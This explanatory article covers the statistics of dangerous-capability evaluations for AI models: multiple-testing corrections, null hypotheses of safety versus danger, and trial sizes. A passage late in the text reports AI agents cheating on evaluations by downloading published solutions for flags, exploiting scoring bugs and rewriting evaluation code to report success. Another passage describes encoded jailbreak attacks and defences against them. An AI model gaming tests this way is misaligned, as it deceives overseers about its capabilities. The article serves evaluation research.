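# Why running many tests distorts claims of AI danger and claims of AI safety in different ways

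## Tests for dangerous capabilities and the two claims they support

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a beginner through laboratory work on a virus. Companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier models, run these tests before release, and a few government institutes run their own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry association, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

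CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens a barrier that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. An impressive skill may therefore not be dangerous. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for a model to attack. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts with a network connection and no login credentials, and it succeeds if it recovers the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. The designers planted no route to that goal. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve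 Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, a common practice because safety training can mask abilities that an attacker could reach with a simple workaround. The range also had no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of one ability under one set of conditions, but it doesn't show how the models would fare against an alert security team.

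Biological tests often involve human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person can do. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to work, without an instructor, through five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 participants with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

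### From results to decisions

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and how the developer tests for those capabilities. The developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. Each capability has a threshold, and the developer tests whether the model has crossed it.

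The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of tests that starts with a simple comparison. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, testing may stop there. If it does not, testers look at "bottlenecks", the specific skills that experts think stand between a would-be attacker and success. A model that clears every known bottleneck may go on to a simulation of the whole threat, like the one Hong and colleagues ran. When a model crosses a threshold, some frameworks require predetermined safeguards or security measures, and others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, for example, that OpenAI already puts both Astra models at the critical cyber level of its own framework.

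### The two claims

Results of this kind feed one of two claims. A danger claim is a claim that a model has at least one hazardous capability out of those tested. A safety claim is a claim that it has none of them, each judged against a stated limit. Write $H_i$ for "the model's ability in area $i$ exceeds the limit for that area", with $m$ areas in all. Then

$$\text{Danger} = H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_m$$

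$$\text{Safety} = (\text{not } H_1) \text{ and } (\text{not } H_2) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } (\text{not } H_m)$$

Each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true of any given model, provided both use the same list of hazards and the same limits. In public argument they often don't, so people can cite the same trial for opposite conclusions while agreeing on its facts. In a post hoc analysis of the biology trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the limit is "any help at all", this result leans towards danger, because the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and by that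 limit the same result looks reassuring.

Even with the limits fixed, the two claims need different evidence, despite their logical symmetry. To establish a danger claim, a tester needs to find only one hazard. They can start with the likeliest area, push the model as hard as they know how, and stop when it succeeds. A safety claim requires them to cover every area on the list with a test that would catch the hazard if it were there, and one bad result is enough to defeat the claim. The danger claim therefore uses an at-least-one rule for combining tests, and the safety claim uses an all-must-pass rule. A tester may also fail to establish either claim.

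In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS cites another study, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The laboratory trial found no significant difference. Someone making a danger claim can rely on the strongest of these three results, while someone making a safety claim has to account for all three. But the strongest result is evidence only for the hazard it measures, and writing a protocol is some way short of producing a virus.

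### One test on one capability

Suppose a tester gives a model ten independent attempts at a break-in exercise. Suppose also that experts consider a model harmless if its long-run success rate is 10% or less and hazardous if the rate is 50% or more. (These limits are invented.) Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the long-run rate, so by chance the test can indicate a hazard that is absent (a false alarm) or indicate no hazard when one is present (a missed hazard).

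The standard method begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption the tester keeps unless the data would be too surprising if it were true. Here the null is that the model is harmless (a null of safety). The tester then picks a significance level, or alpha, which is the highest accepted probability of rejecting the null when it is true, usually 0.05. A harmless model with a success rate of 10% will succeed on three or more of the ten attempts about 7% of the time, which is above alpha, and on four or more about 1.3% of the time, so the tester raises the alarm at four successes. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false by a stated amount. A model with a success rate of 50% reaches four successes 83% of the time, so the power is 83%, and the tester misses the hazard in the other 17% of cases.

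The tester can instead start from a null of danger, assuming that the model is hazardous until the data overturn that. A hazardous model with a 50% success rate solves two or fewer attempts 5.5% of the time, just over the permitted level, and one or none 1.1% of the time. The tester may therefore certify the model only if it succeeds at most once. A harmless model with a 10% success rate passes 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time, it is still classed as hazardous, which is a false alarm.

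| | Null of safety | Null of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Success rate is 10% or less | Success rate is 50% or more |
| Result that overturns it | Four or more successes | One success or none |
| Chance of a false alarm (true rate 10%) | 1.3%, held down by alpha | 26% |
| Chance of a missed hazard (true rate 50%) | 17% | 1.1%, held down by alpha |

Two or three successes reject neither null hypothesis, so they support neither the claim of danger nor the claim of safety. Real results can fall in this gap. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved an earlier and easier AISI cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first round of testing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model solved it in 6 of 10. Under the invented limits, the first result would support neither claim, and the second would support the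 claim of danger.

Textbooks call wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis a type I error and wrongly failing to reject it a type II error. Those labels can mislead here because they swap when the null does. A type I error is a false alarm if the null is that the system is safe, but a missed hazard if the null is that it is dangerous. Two regulators could therefore both require a type I error rate below 5% and protect the public from opposite mistakes. The terms "false alarm" and "missed hazard" keep their meaning under either null.

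Most uplift studies take safety as the null hypothesis. Hong and colleagues took as their null that AI access gives no advantage, and reported a P value of 0.759 for the main outcome. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true, so 0.759 gives no reason to reject it. But so few participants finished in either group that the trial had little power to reject the null even if it were false. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a power of at least 95% at an alpha of 0.05 for studies like this. The ten-attempt test falls short of that, but three more attempts would be enough. A laboratory trial in which one person in sixteen or seventeen succeeds would need many more participants.

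### Where multiplicity comes from

Developers run multiple tests for dangerous capabilities. Making several tests, comparisons or attempts instead of one changes error rates, an effect called multiplicity. AI testing has many sources of it.

Testers look for several hazards, and each has many tasks. AISI's set of short cyber exercises has 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Testers can also vary the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts they use to bring out what a model can do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling method, so a tester can change the rate without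 changing the model. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) on each short exercise. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises every time, and when AISI lifted the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well.

A developer may test several versions of a model in the weeks before a release, which multiplies the number of results again. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview also solved a second AISI range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With four hazards, twenty tasks for each, three elicitation settings and two versions, there are already 480 separate results.

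Ten attempts at one exercise count as a single test with ten observations if the tester adds up the successes and applies a rule fixed beforehand. If any one success is enough to raise the alarm, the attempts become ten tests, and the harmless model in the earlier example raises it 65% of the time instead of 1.3%. Sometimes one success in ten is a real danger, because an attacker can retry too, and in that case the limit should not have treated a 10% success rate as harmless. Testers also have to decide which runs count. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that one run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, which is why the model's record is 11 out of 11 and not 11 out of 12.

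Choices in the analysis add comparisons even after testing ends. In the biology trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, with a P value of 0.059, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the P value was 0.025, which is below it. Hong and colleagues published both results, but a reader shown only one would get a different impression of what AI did for novices.

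Researchers who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups, where researchers should expect at least one spurious finding if they don't adjust for the number of comparisons. A common adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold (alpha) by the number of tests. But Vaccaro and colleagues want corrections in uplift studies to be lenient, because strict ones can hide real risks, and they ask researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results side by side.

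Suppose the ten-attempt test is one of five, and the tester corrects for multiplicity by cutting alpha from 0.05 to 0.01. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, raising an alarm now takes five successes instead of four, and the chance of missing a hazardous model rises from 17% to 38%. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, only a model that fails all ten attempts can now be certified safe. Whether the correction makes a conclusion about an AI model more cautious therefore depends on which null hypothesis the tester chose.

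## How many tests multiply false alarms of danger

Suppose a model has none of the hazards its developer tests for, and the null hypothesis of every test is that the model is safe. Each test still has some chance of a false alarm. Under the at-least-one rule, a single alarm is enough to claim danger, so the developer needs to know the familywise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly rejecting at least one null hypothesis in a set of tests.

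If one test raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, it correctly raises none with probability $1-\alpha$. If $m$ tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all of them correctly raise no alarm is $(1-\alpha)^m$. The probability of at least one false alarm is what remains:

$$\text{Familywise error rate} = 1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

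If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with alpha at 0.05, the chance that at least one falsely indicates danger (the familywise error rate) is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, separates this probability from the expected number of false alarms, $m\alpha$. For 20 tests, the expected number is one. For 100 tests, it is five and keeps growing as tests are added, while the familywise error rate is already 99% and can hardly rise further. A developer with 480 separate results, each tested at 0.05, should expect about 24 false alarms from a harmless model.

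Alpha is only the maximum false alarm rate, and the actual rate is often well below it in tests with few attempts. The ten-attempt break-in exercise has a false alarm rate of 1.3%, so 20 such exercises have a familywise error rate of 23%. If the tester lowers the threshold from four successes to three, the familywise error rate rises to 77%.

### Tests that share their errors

Tests of one AI model are rarely independent. They often use the same software tools and the same automated grader, and a skill that helps on one task tends to help on others. This positive correlation usually lowers the familywise error rate, because false alarms tend to occur together. If all 20 tests always agreed, they would amount to a single test, and the rate would fall to 5%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 and each is a one-sided test on a normally distributed score, the rate for 20 tests is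 about 34%.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the effect by simulating four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and comparing them in all six possible pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19.2% of 2,000 repeats, compared with the 26.5% that the formula gives for six independent tests. The simulated tests were not independent, because each model took part in three of them and a lucky run by one model affected all three results.

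Correlation between tests doesn't change the expected number of false alarms. Twenty tests at the 0.05 level still produce one on average, but when the tests are correlated, most of the harmless models produce none and a few produce several. If a grader is too lenient, a model may appear to cross its limits in hacking, chemistry and biology at once, and a reader could easily mistake three alarms with a single cause for three separate pieces of evidence.

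### Three corrections on one list of results

Suppose 20 tests of a model give six P values below 0.05, as in the table. Without correction, the developer would raise six alarms. Each correction sets stricter limits.

| Rank | P value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
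| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |
| Alarms raised | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 20 and compares every P value with 0.0025. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and 20 times 0.0025 is 0.05. This holds however the tests are correlated, although positive correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, it reduced the familywise error rate to 4.2%, below the 5% it allows.

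Holm's procedure sorts the P values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with a limit of $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.0027 passes, because by that stage only 18 hypotheses remain and the limit is 0.05/18. The procedure still keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most $\alpha$. Suppose that $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, all $m_0$ are still on the list, so the limit is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of their P values falls that low is at most $\alpha$, by the same sum as before. The extra allowance is small but occasionally decides a result. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, one candidate decision rule passed under Holm, after six others had passed, but failed under Bonferroni.

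The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It compares the $i$-th smallest P value with a limit of $i\alpha/m$, finds the largest P value that meets its limit, and rejects the null hypotheses for that P value and all smaller ones. In the example, that value is 0.008. If the fifth P value had been 0.012, it would have met its limit of 0.0125 and the procedure would have raised five alarms, even if the fourth had missed its limit.

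*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of how to make models less prone to agree with their users, applied this procedure to 166 tests, and 77 remained significant. On average, no more than 5% of such results should be false, or about four of the 77, but the procedure does not show which ones. That may be acceptable for a list of capabilities that need a closer look, but less so if each capability on the list triggers expensive safeguards.

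Bonferroni and Holm are equivalent for testing the claim that a model has at least one hazard. Both set the same limit for the smallest P value, so either both raise an alarm or neither does. Holm's only advantage is that it can identify further hazards. Benjamini–Hochberg also controls false alarms for this claim, provided the tests are independent or positively dependent. If a model is entirely harmless, every alarm is false, so the share of false alarms is 100% whenever there is any alarm. Holding the expected share to 5% therefore also holds the familywise error rate to 5%. The procedure lets in more false alarms only when some hazards are real.

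The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections often give the same answer. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, ran 20 tests. Three had P values below 0.05, and only the smallest, 0.00125, remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. The other two, 0.028 and 0.035, would also have failed under Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg.

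### The price in missed hazards

A stricter limit also makes real hazards harder to detect. Take a one-sided test that turns a model's performance into a standardised score. For a harmless model the score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a hazardous model the mean is $\delta$. The tester raises the alarm above a cut-off $z_{1-\alpha}$, so

$$\text{Power} = \Phi(\delta - z_{1-\alpha})$$

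where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an alpha of 0.05 the cut-off is 1.645, and a hazard with a $\delta$ of 2.49 gives the conventional power of 80%. Correcting for 20 tests lowers alpha to 0.0025 and raises the cut-off to 2.81. The power drops to $\Phi(-0.32)$, or 37%, and the chance of missing the hazard rises from 20% to 63%.

| Number of independent tests | Familywise error rate without correction | Alpha per test after Bonferroni | Chance of missing a given hazard after correction |
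|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 44% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 54% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0005 | 79% |

The last column applies to one hazard at a time. A model with three hazards gives the tester three chances to detect danger, and if the tests are independent, the probability of missing all three hazards after correcting for 20 tests is about 25%. With the correction, a tester is therefore most likely to miss the danger entirely when a model has only one hazard.

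A developer can restore the lost power by collecting more data. Getting back to 80% power at an alpha of 0.0025 takes about 2.15 times as many observations on every test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.11 times the sample, for correcting 40 comparisons between models. This may mean a larger computing bill for a set of multiple-choice questions, but a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would have to recruit more than 300 people for eight weeks.

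Retesting only the capabilities that raised an alarm takes less work than retesting all of them. Suppose the developer runs all 20 tests at a 0.05 threshold, repeats each positive one with fresh attempts at the same threshold, and claims danger only if the repeat is also positive. A harmless capability tests positive both times with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which is the rate Bonferroni allows. A real hazard does so with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, compared with 37% under Bonferroni. A harmless model requires one repeat on average. The developer has to fix the rule beforehand, and the repeat catches only chance errors, because a faulty grader will make the same mistake again.

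### Which claims need the correction

Whether a developer should lower alpha after running many tests depends on the claim. Rubin's *Multiple testing*, a summary of a 2021 paper, distinguishes three ways of using a set of tests. Researchers may claim that at least one hypothesis holds, that all of them hold, or that a particular one holds. Only the first claim calls for a lower alpha, because each extra test adds another way to be wrong about it. Researchers who claim that all the hypotheses hold can keep alpha as it is, since they can reach a wrong conclusion only if every test rejects its null hypothesis. A claim about a particular hypothesis rests on one test, whose error rate is alpha however many other tests the researchers ran.

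For example, a study that tests whether jelly beans of 20 colours cause acne needs to correct for multiple tests if it claims that at least one colour causes acne, but not if it claims that green jelly beans do. The statistician John Tukey made the same point in 1953 about diagnosing diabetes. A doctor deciding how to treat John Jones looks at his blood sugar, and the decision should not change because the same technician analysed samples from 19 other patients that morning. But Tukey firmly opposed leaving alpha, the significance threshold, unadjusted when researchers draw a joint conclusion from many comparisons.

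Many decisions in frontier safety frameworks resemble the doctor's. If a model crosses the cyber threshold, the developer adds cyber safeguards, and the need for them doesn't depend on how many chemistry tests the developer ran. Correcting the cyber test for 19 unrelated tests would raise the chance of missing a real hacking ability from 20% to 63% without making any claim about hacking more accurate. With 20 such thresholds, the developer should still expect to add one unnecessary set of safeguards to a harmless model. That is an expense, but the error rate of each decision is still 5%.

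But if any single alarm would lead to the same action, such as holding back the release or announcing that the model is dangerous, the developer is relying on an at-least-one claim and the 64% applies. Likewise, within a single capability, a developer that treats success on any of five cyber tests as crossing the cyber threshold should correct for five tests, whatever it does in biology. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) says that families should group tests "by their claims, not by convenience".

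Researchers often ignore the difference between a joint claim about several tests and a separate claim about each one. Rubin's 2024 article cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 papers from two journals. All 109 papers corrected for multiple tests but interpreted each test individually, so the correction reduced their statistical power in order to protect a joint claim that they never made.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) sets out the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that searching through many tests raises the error rate of a single reported result, a view Rubin disputes. Suppose a researcher runs 20 tests, finds that only the thirteenth is significant, and reports that one. Mayo counts the search as part of the procedure, so for her the error rate is up to 64%. Rubin argues that the published claim concerns only one hypothesis, so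 its error rate remains 5%.

A developer can settle most such cases by asking what it would have done if a different test had come out positive. If it would have made the same announcement about another hazard, the claim is really an at-least-one claim, and Mayo's figure is the useful one. If it had decided in advance that a positive cyber test would trigger cyber safeguards, there was no search, and Rubin's figure applies. Searches that never reach the published record are a problem of selective reporting.

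In the biology trial, whether a result is significant depends on the claim being tested. The researchers compared four tasks separately, and the P value for growing cells was 0.025 among participants who attended regularly. Claiming that AI helped these participants with at least one of the four tasks requires a P value of 0.0125 or less under Bonferroni, so this result isn't enough. Someone who set out to ask only about growing cells, in only that group, can use 0.05 and call the result significant. But no framework has a threshold for growing cells, so this narrower claim is of little use for deciding on safeguards.

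### When a success is a false alarm

It may seem odd to apply this to a model that has broken into a simulated company, because failing other tests doesn't change whether it recovered the administrator's password. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take this position in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability and sets a lower bound on what the system can do.

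The objection is right for existence claims, such as "the model did this at least once". The null hypothesis is that the model cannot do the task at all. If that is true and the grading is sound, the probability of a success on each test is zero, so $1-(1-0)^m$ is zero for any number of tests $m$. A tester can therefore search a thousand exercises for one genuine success and report it without correcting for the number of tests.

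However, the grading has to be sound. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a thousand, and a tester gives an incapable model ten attempts at each of 70 exercises. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 50%. If the grader wrongly passes one in a hundred, the chance is above 99%.

False successes do occur. Many cyber exercises hide a secret string of text, called a flag, on the target system, and the model proves its success by submitting the flag. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes models that got the right answer without solving the challenge as intended. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and submitted the flag it found there. Across the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark, CAISI identified three such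 instances for GPT-5 and one for o3, an older OpenAI model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects further cases, in which AI agents exploited scoring bugs, rewrote the evaluation code to report success, or copied a fix from the later history of the program they were supposed to repair.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models cheated in AISI's cyber evaluations, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are far above one in a thousand, although some attempts fail and testers catch others. Cheating also complicates the idea of a false alarm. A model that gets the flag by looking it up or by attacking the testing infrastructure has not shown that it can hack the target, but the attack may show a different skill that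 the developer should worry about.

An existence claim is easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the log of what the agent did, and point out that people can verify each case by hand when incidents are rare. A developer with one alarming success in 700 attempts has only one log to read, and reading it will usually be more useful than dividing alpha by 700.

Most danger claims assert more than that a capability exists. "The model breaks into networks like this one at least half the time" is a claim about a rate, and a harmless model can score high by luck. "The model makes beginners more successful" compares two groups of people, and some beginners succeed without AI, as five did in the biology trial. Every test of either kind of claim has some chance of a false alarm, so the familywise formula applies in full.

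Claims about real-world danger also require an inference from test results to real conditions. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. A test can therefore overstate or understate the danger. It produces false alarms when it is easier than the real task. Passing a biology exam doesn't show that a model can find the fault in a failed experiment, and a model that can find the fault when an expert describes the experiment may still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to describe.

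Correcting for multiple tests does not compensate for an easy test. Rubin emphasises in a 2026 article that a type I error rate covers only random sampling error, not mistakes in the design, the measurements or the theory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An effect that clear would survive a correction for thousands of tests. But it supports a claim of danger about answering questions and writing code at a computer, and the laboratory trial found no significant gain. Participants in both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching it.

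Even that trial made the job easier than an attacker would find it. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to buy materials. A more convincing test would have novices do everything themselves, from finding a protocol to setting up a workspace, with a harmless virus as the goal. A developer who commits to such a test before seeing the results of easier ones will find it harder to dismiss a success as just another easy test passed.

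### Good news of the same form

The at-least-one claims so far have been claims of danger, so their errors have been false alarms. A claim of safety can take the same form, such as "this safeguard works against at least one kind of attack." If a company tests a useless filter on 20 kinds of attack, each at an alpha of 0.05, it has up to a 64% chance of finding at least one on which the filter seems to help. This error is false reassurance, which can lead to a missed hazard, so correcting for multiple tests makes the conclusion more cautious.

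In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested defences against "encoded" attacks, in which the attacker disguises a harmful request, for example as a programming exercise. One defence is a gate, a separate model that checks each request and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Another, called ECSO, rechecks the model's answer when a request comes with an image, and a third compares answers to several paraphrases of the request. They scored each defence under two protocols. The "deployable" protocol gave the defence only the disguised text that an attacker would send. The "granted" protocol also gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no defence would have in real use.

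The researchers made 54 comparisons. If there had been no real effects and the comparisons had been independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 0.05 level would have been 94%. They reasoned that the comparisons answered different questions, so they defined four families in advance, one for each question, and applied Holm's procedure within each family rather than one correction across all 54. Twenty-four comparisons remained significant after correction.

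The family of tests for whether the defences reduced successful attacks had 24 comparisons, covering three defences, two models, two disguises and two protocols. Twelve remained significant after the correction, but only three of those came from the deployable protocol. ECSO's measured effects under that protocol were reductions of 2, 7 and 1 percentage points and an increase of 4, and none was significant even before the correction.

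The three survivors support the claim that some defence helps against some attack on some model. A company that wants to say its safeguard stops every listed attack is making an all-must-pass claim, which requires every comparison to succeed. The other nine survivors are less reassuring than their P values suggest. The gate cut successful attacks by 38 to 59 points under the granted protocol, compared with 9 to 20 under the deployable one. Each of the inflated results from the granted protocol had a P value below one in ten billion, and Holm's procedure did not remove them because they were not due to chance.

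Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one of their gates, which can read both images and text, treated harmless requests differently in the two forms. Neither of the two comparisons was significant after correction, and they concluded from this that the gate has no weakness specific to one form. But a stricter alpha makes a non-significant result more likely, whether or not there is a weakness. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* warns against inferring that two things are equivalent from a failure to find a difference after correction.

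## Why the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety by itself

The same mistake is possible with a single test and no correction for multiple testing. When the null hypothesis is safety, readers often take the lack of an alarm as proof that the hazard is absent. The European Environment Agency describes this happening in research on environmental hazards, where people call a study "negative" if it fails to document a hazard with statistical significance. In medicine, *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 randomised trials with negative results and found that 50 of them had more than a 10% risk of missing a treatment that improved outcomes by 50%.

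A missing alarm is evidence of safety only to the extent that a hazardous model would probably have set one off.

### One trial under two null hypotheses

The biology trial had 4 completions out of 77 with AI and 5 out of 76 without, so the ratio of the two success rates is 0.79. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Under their null hypothesis of safety, this result raises no alarm.

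A claim of safety requires the opposite null. The tester names a limit, for example that AI must not double a novice's chance of success, and assumes that the true ratio is at or above it. On the same counts, a standard test gives a P value of about 0.07, which is too high to reject the null at 0.05, so a doubling remains possible. If the limit is a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, the test easily rejects the null.

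| Null hypothesis | P value | Conclusion at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no advantage | 0.759 | No alarm |
| AI at least doubles success | about 0.07 | Doubling not ruled out |
| AI multiplies success by five or more | below 0.01 | Fivefold increase ruled out |

Finding no significant sign of danger is therefore different from ruling out danger above a set limit, and this trial does the second only if the limit is high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside their confidence interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect they designed it to find. They calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

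The scale of the limit matters too. Measured in percentage points, the interval runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, which rules out a gain of 10 points. It doesn't rule out a doubling, because a doubling from 4% to 8% is a gain of only 4 points. A developer who hasn't fixed the scale in advance can pick the more comforting one afterwards.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, turned out to be hazardous. The APPROVe trial compared it with a placebo in 2,586 people. In the first 18 months, serious blood-clotting events were 1.18 times as common with the drug, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 2.15. The difference was not significant, but the interval included a doubling of the risk. In the second 18 months the ratio was 4.45, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004.

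Some regulators avoid the problem by making danger the null hypothesis. Groundwater rules do this for some polluted sites, and the European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* does it for pesticides.

### How many clean trials rule out a rate

For many AI hazards, we want to know how often a model does something harmful, such as giving dangerous instructions in reply to a disguised request. The null of danger is then that the harm rate is at or above a limit $p$. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, sets up its test the same way, so the burden of proof is on showing that bad outcomes are rarer than the limit.

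The simplest such test certifies a model only if every trial is clean. If the trials are independent, a model exactly at the limit passes $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, and a more harmful model passes less often. To keep the chance of a missed hazard at or below alpha, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 1% and alpha at 0.05, this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean trials.

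| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model at this rate passes 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.7% |

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is close to 3, so after $n$ clean trials the tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. Kaur calculates an exact bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, for 520 clean trials, and recommends that developers publish such bounds instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs. Whether one in 174 is low enough depends on how many attempts people make. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, someone who can make 100,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful output.

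A rule that permits no harmful responses also raises many false alarms. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, produces at least one harmful response in 299 trials 78% of the time. A tester can decide beforehand to tolerate one harmful response, but must then run 473 trials to rule out a 1% rate, or 628 trials if tolerating two.

All these figures assume independent trials, and Kaur points out that benchmarks rarely provide them. Authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of size $m$ and responses within a group have correlation $\rho$, a standard approximation divides the number of prompts by

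$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 prompts are equivalent to about 157 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model that represents the correlation directly. Correlation makes a harmful AI model more likely to produce a clean result.

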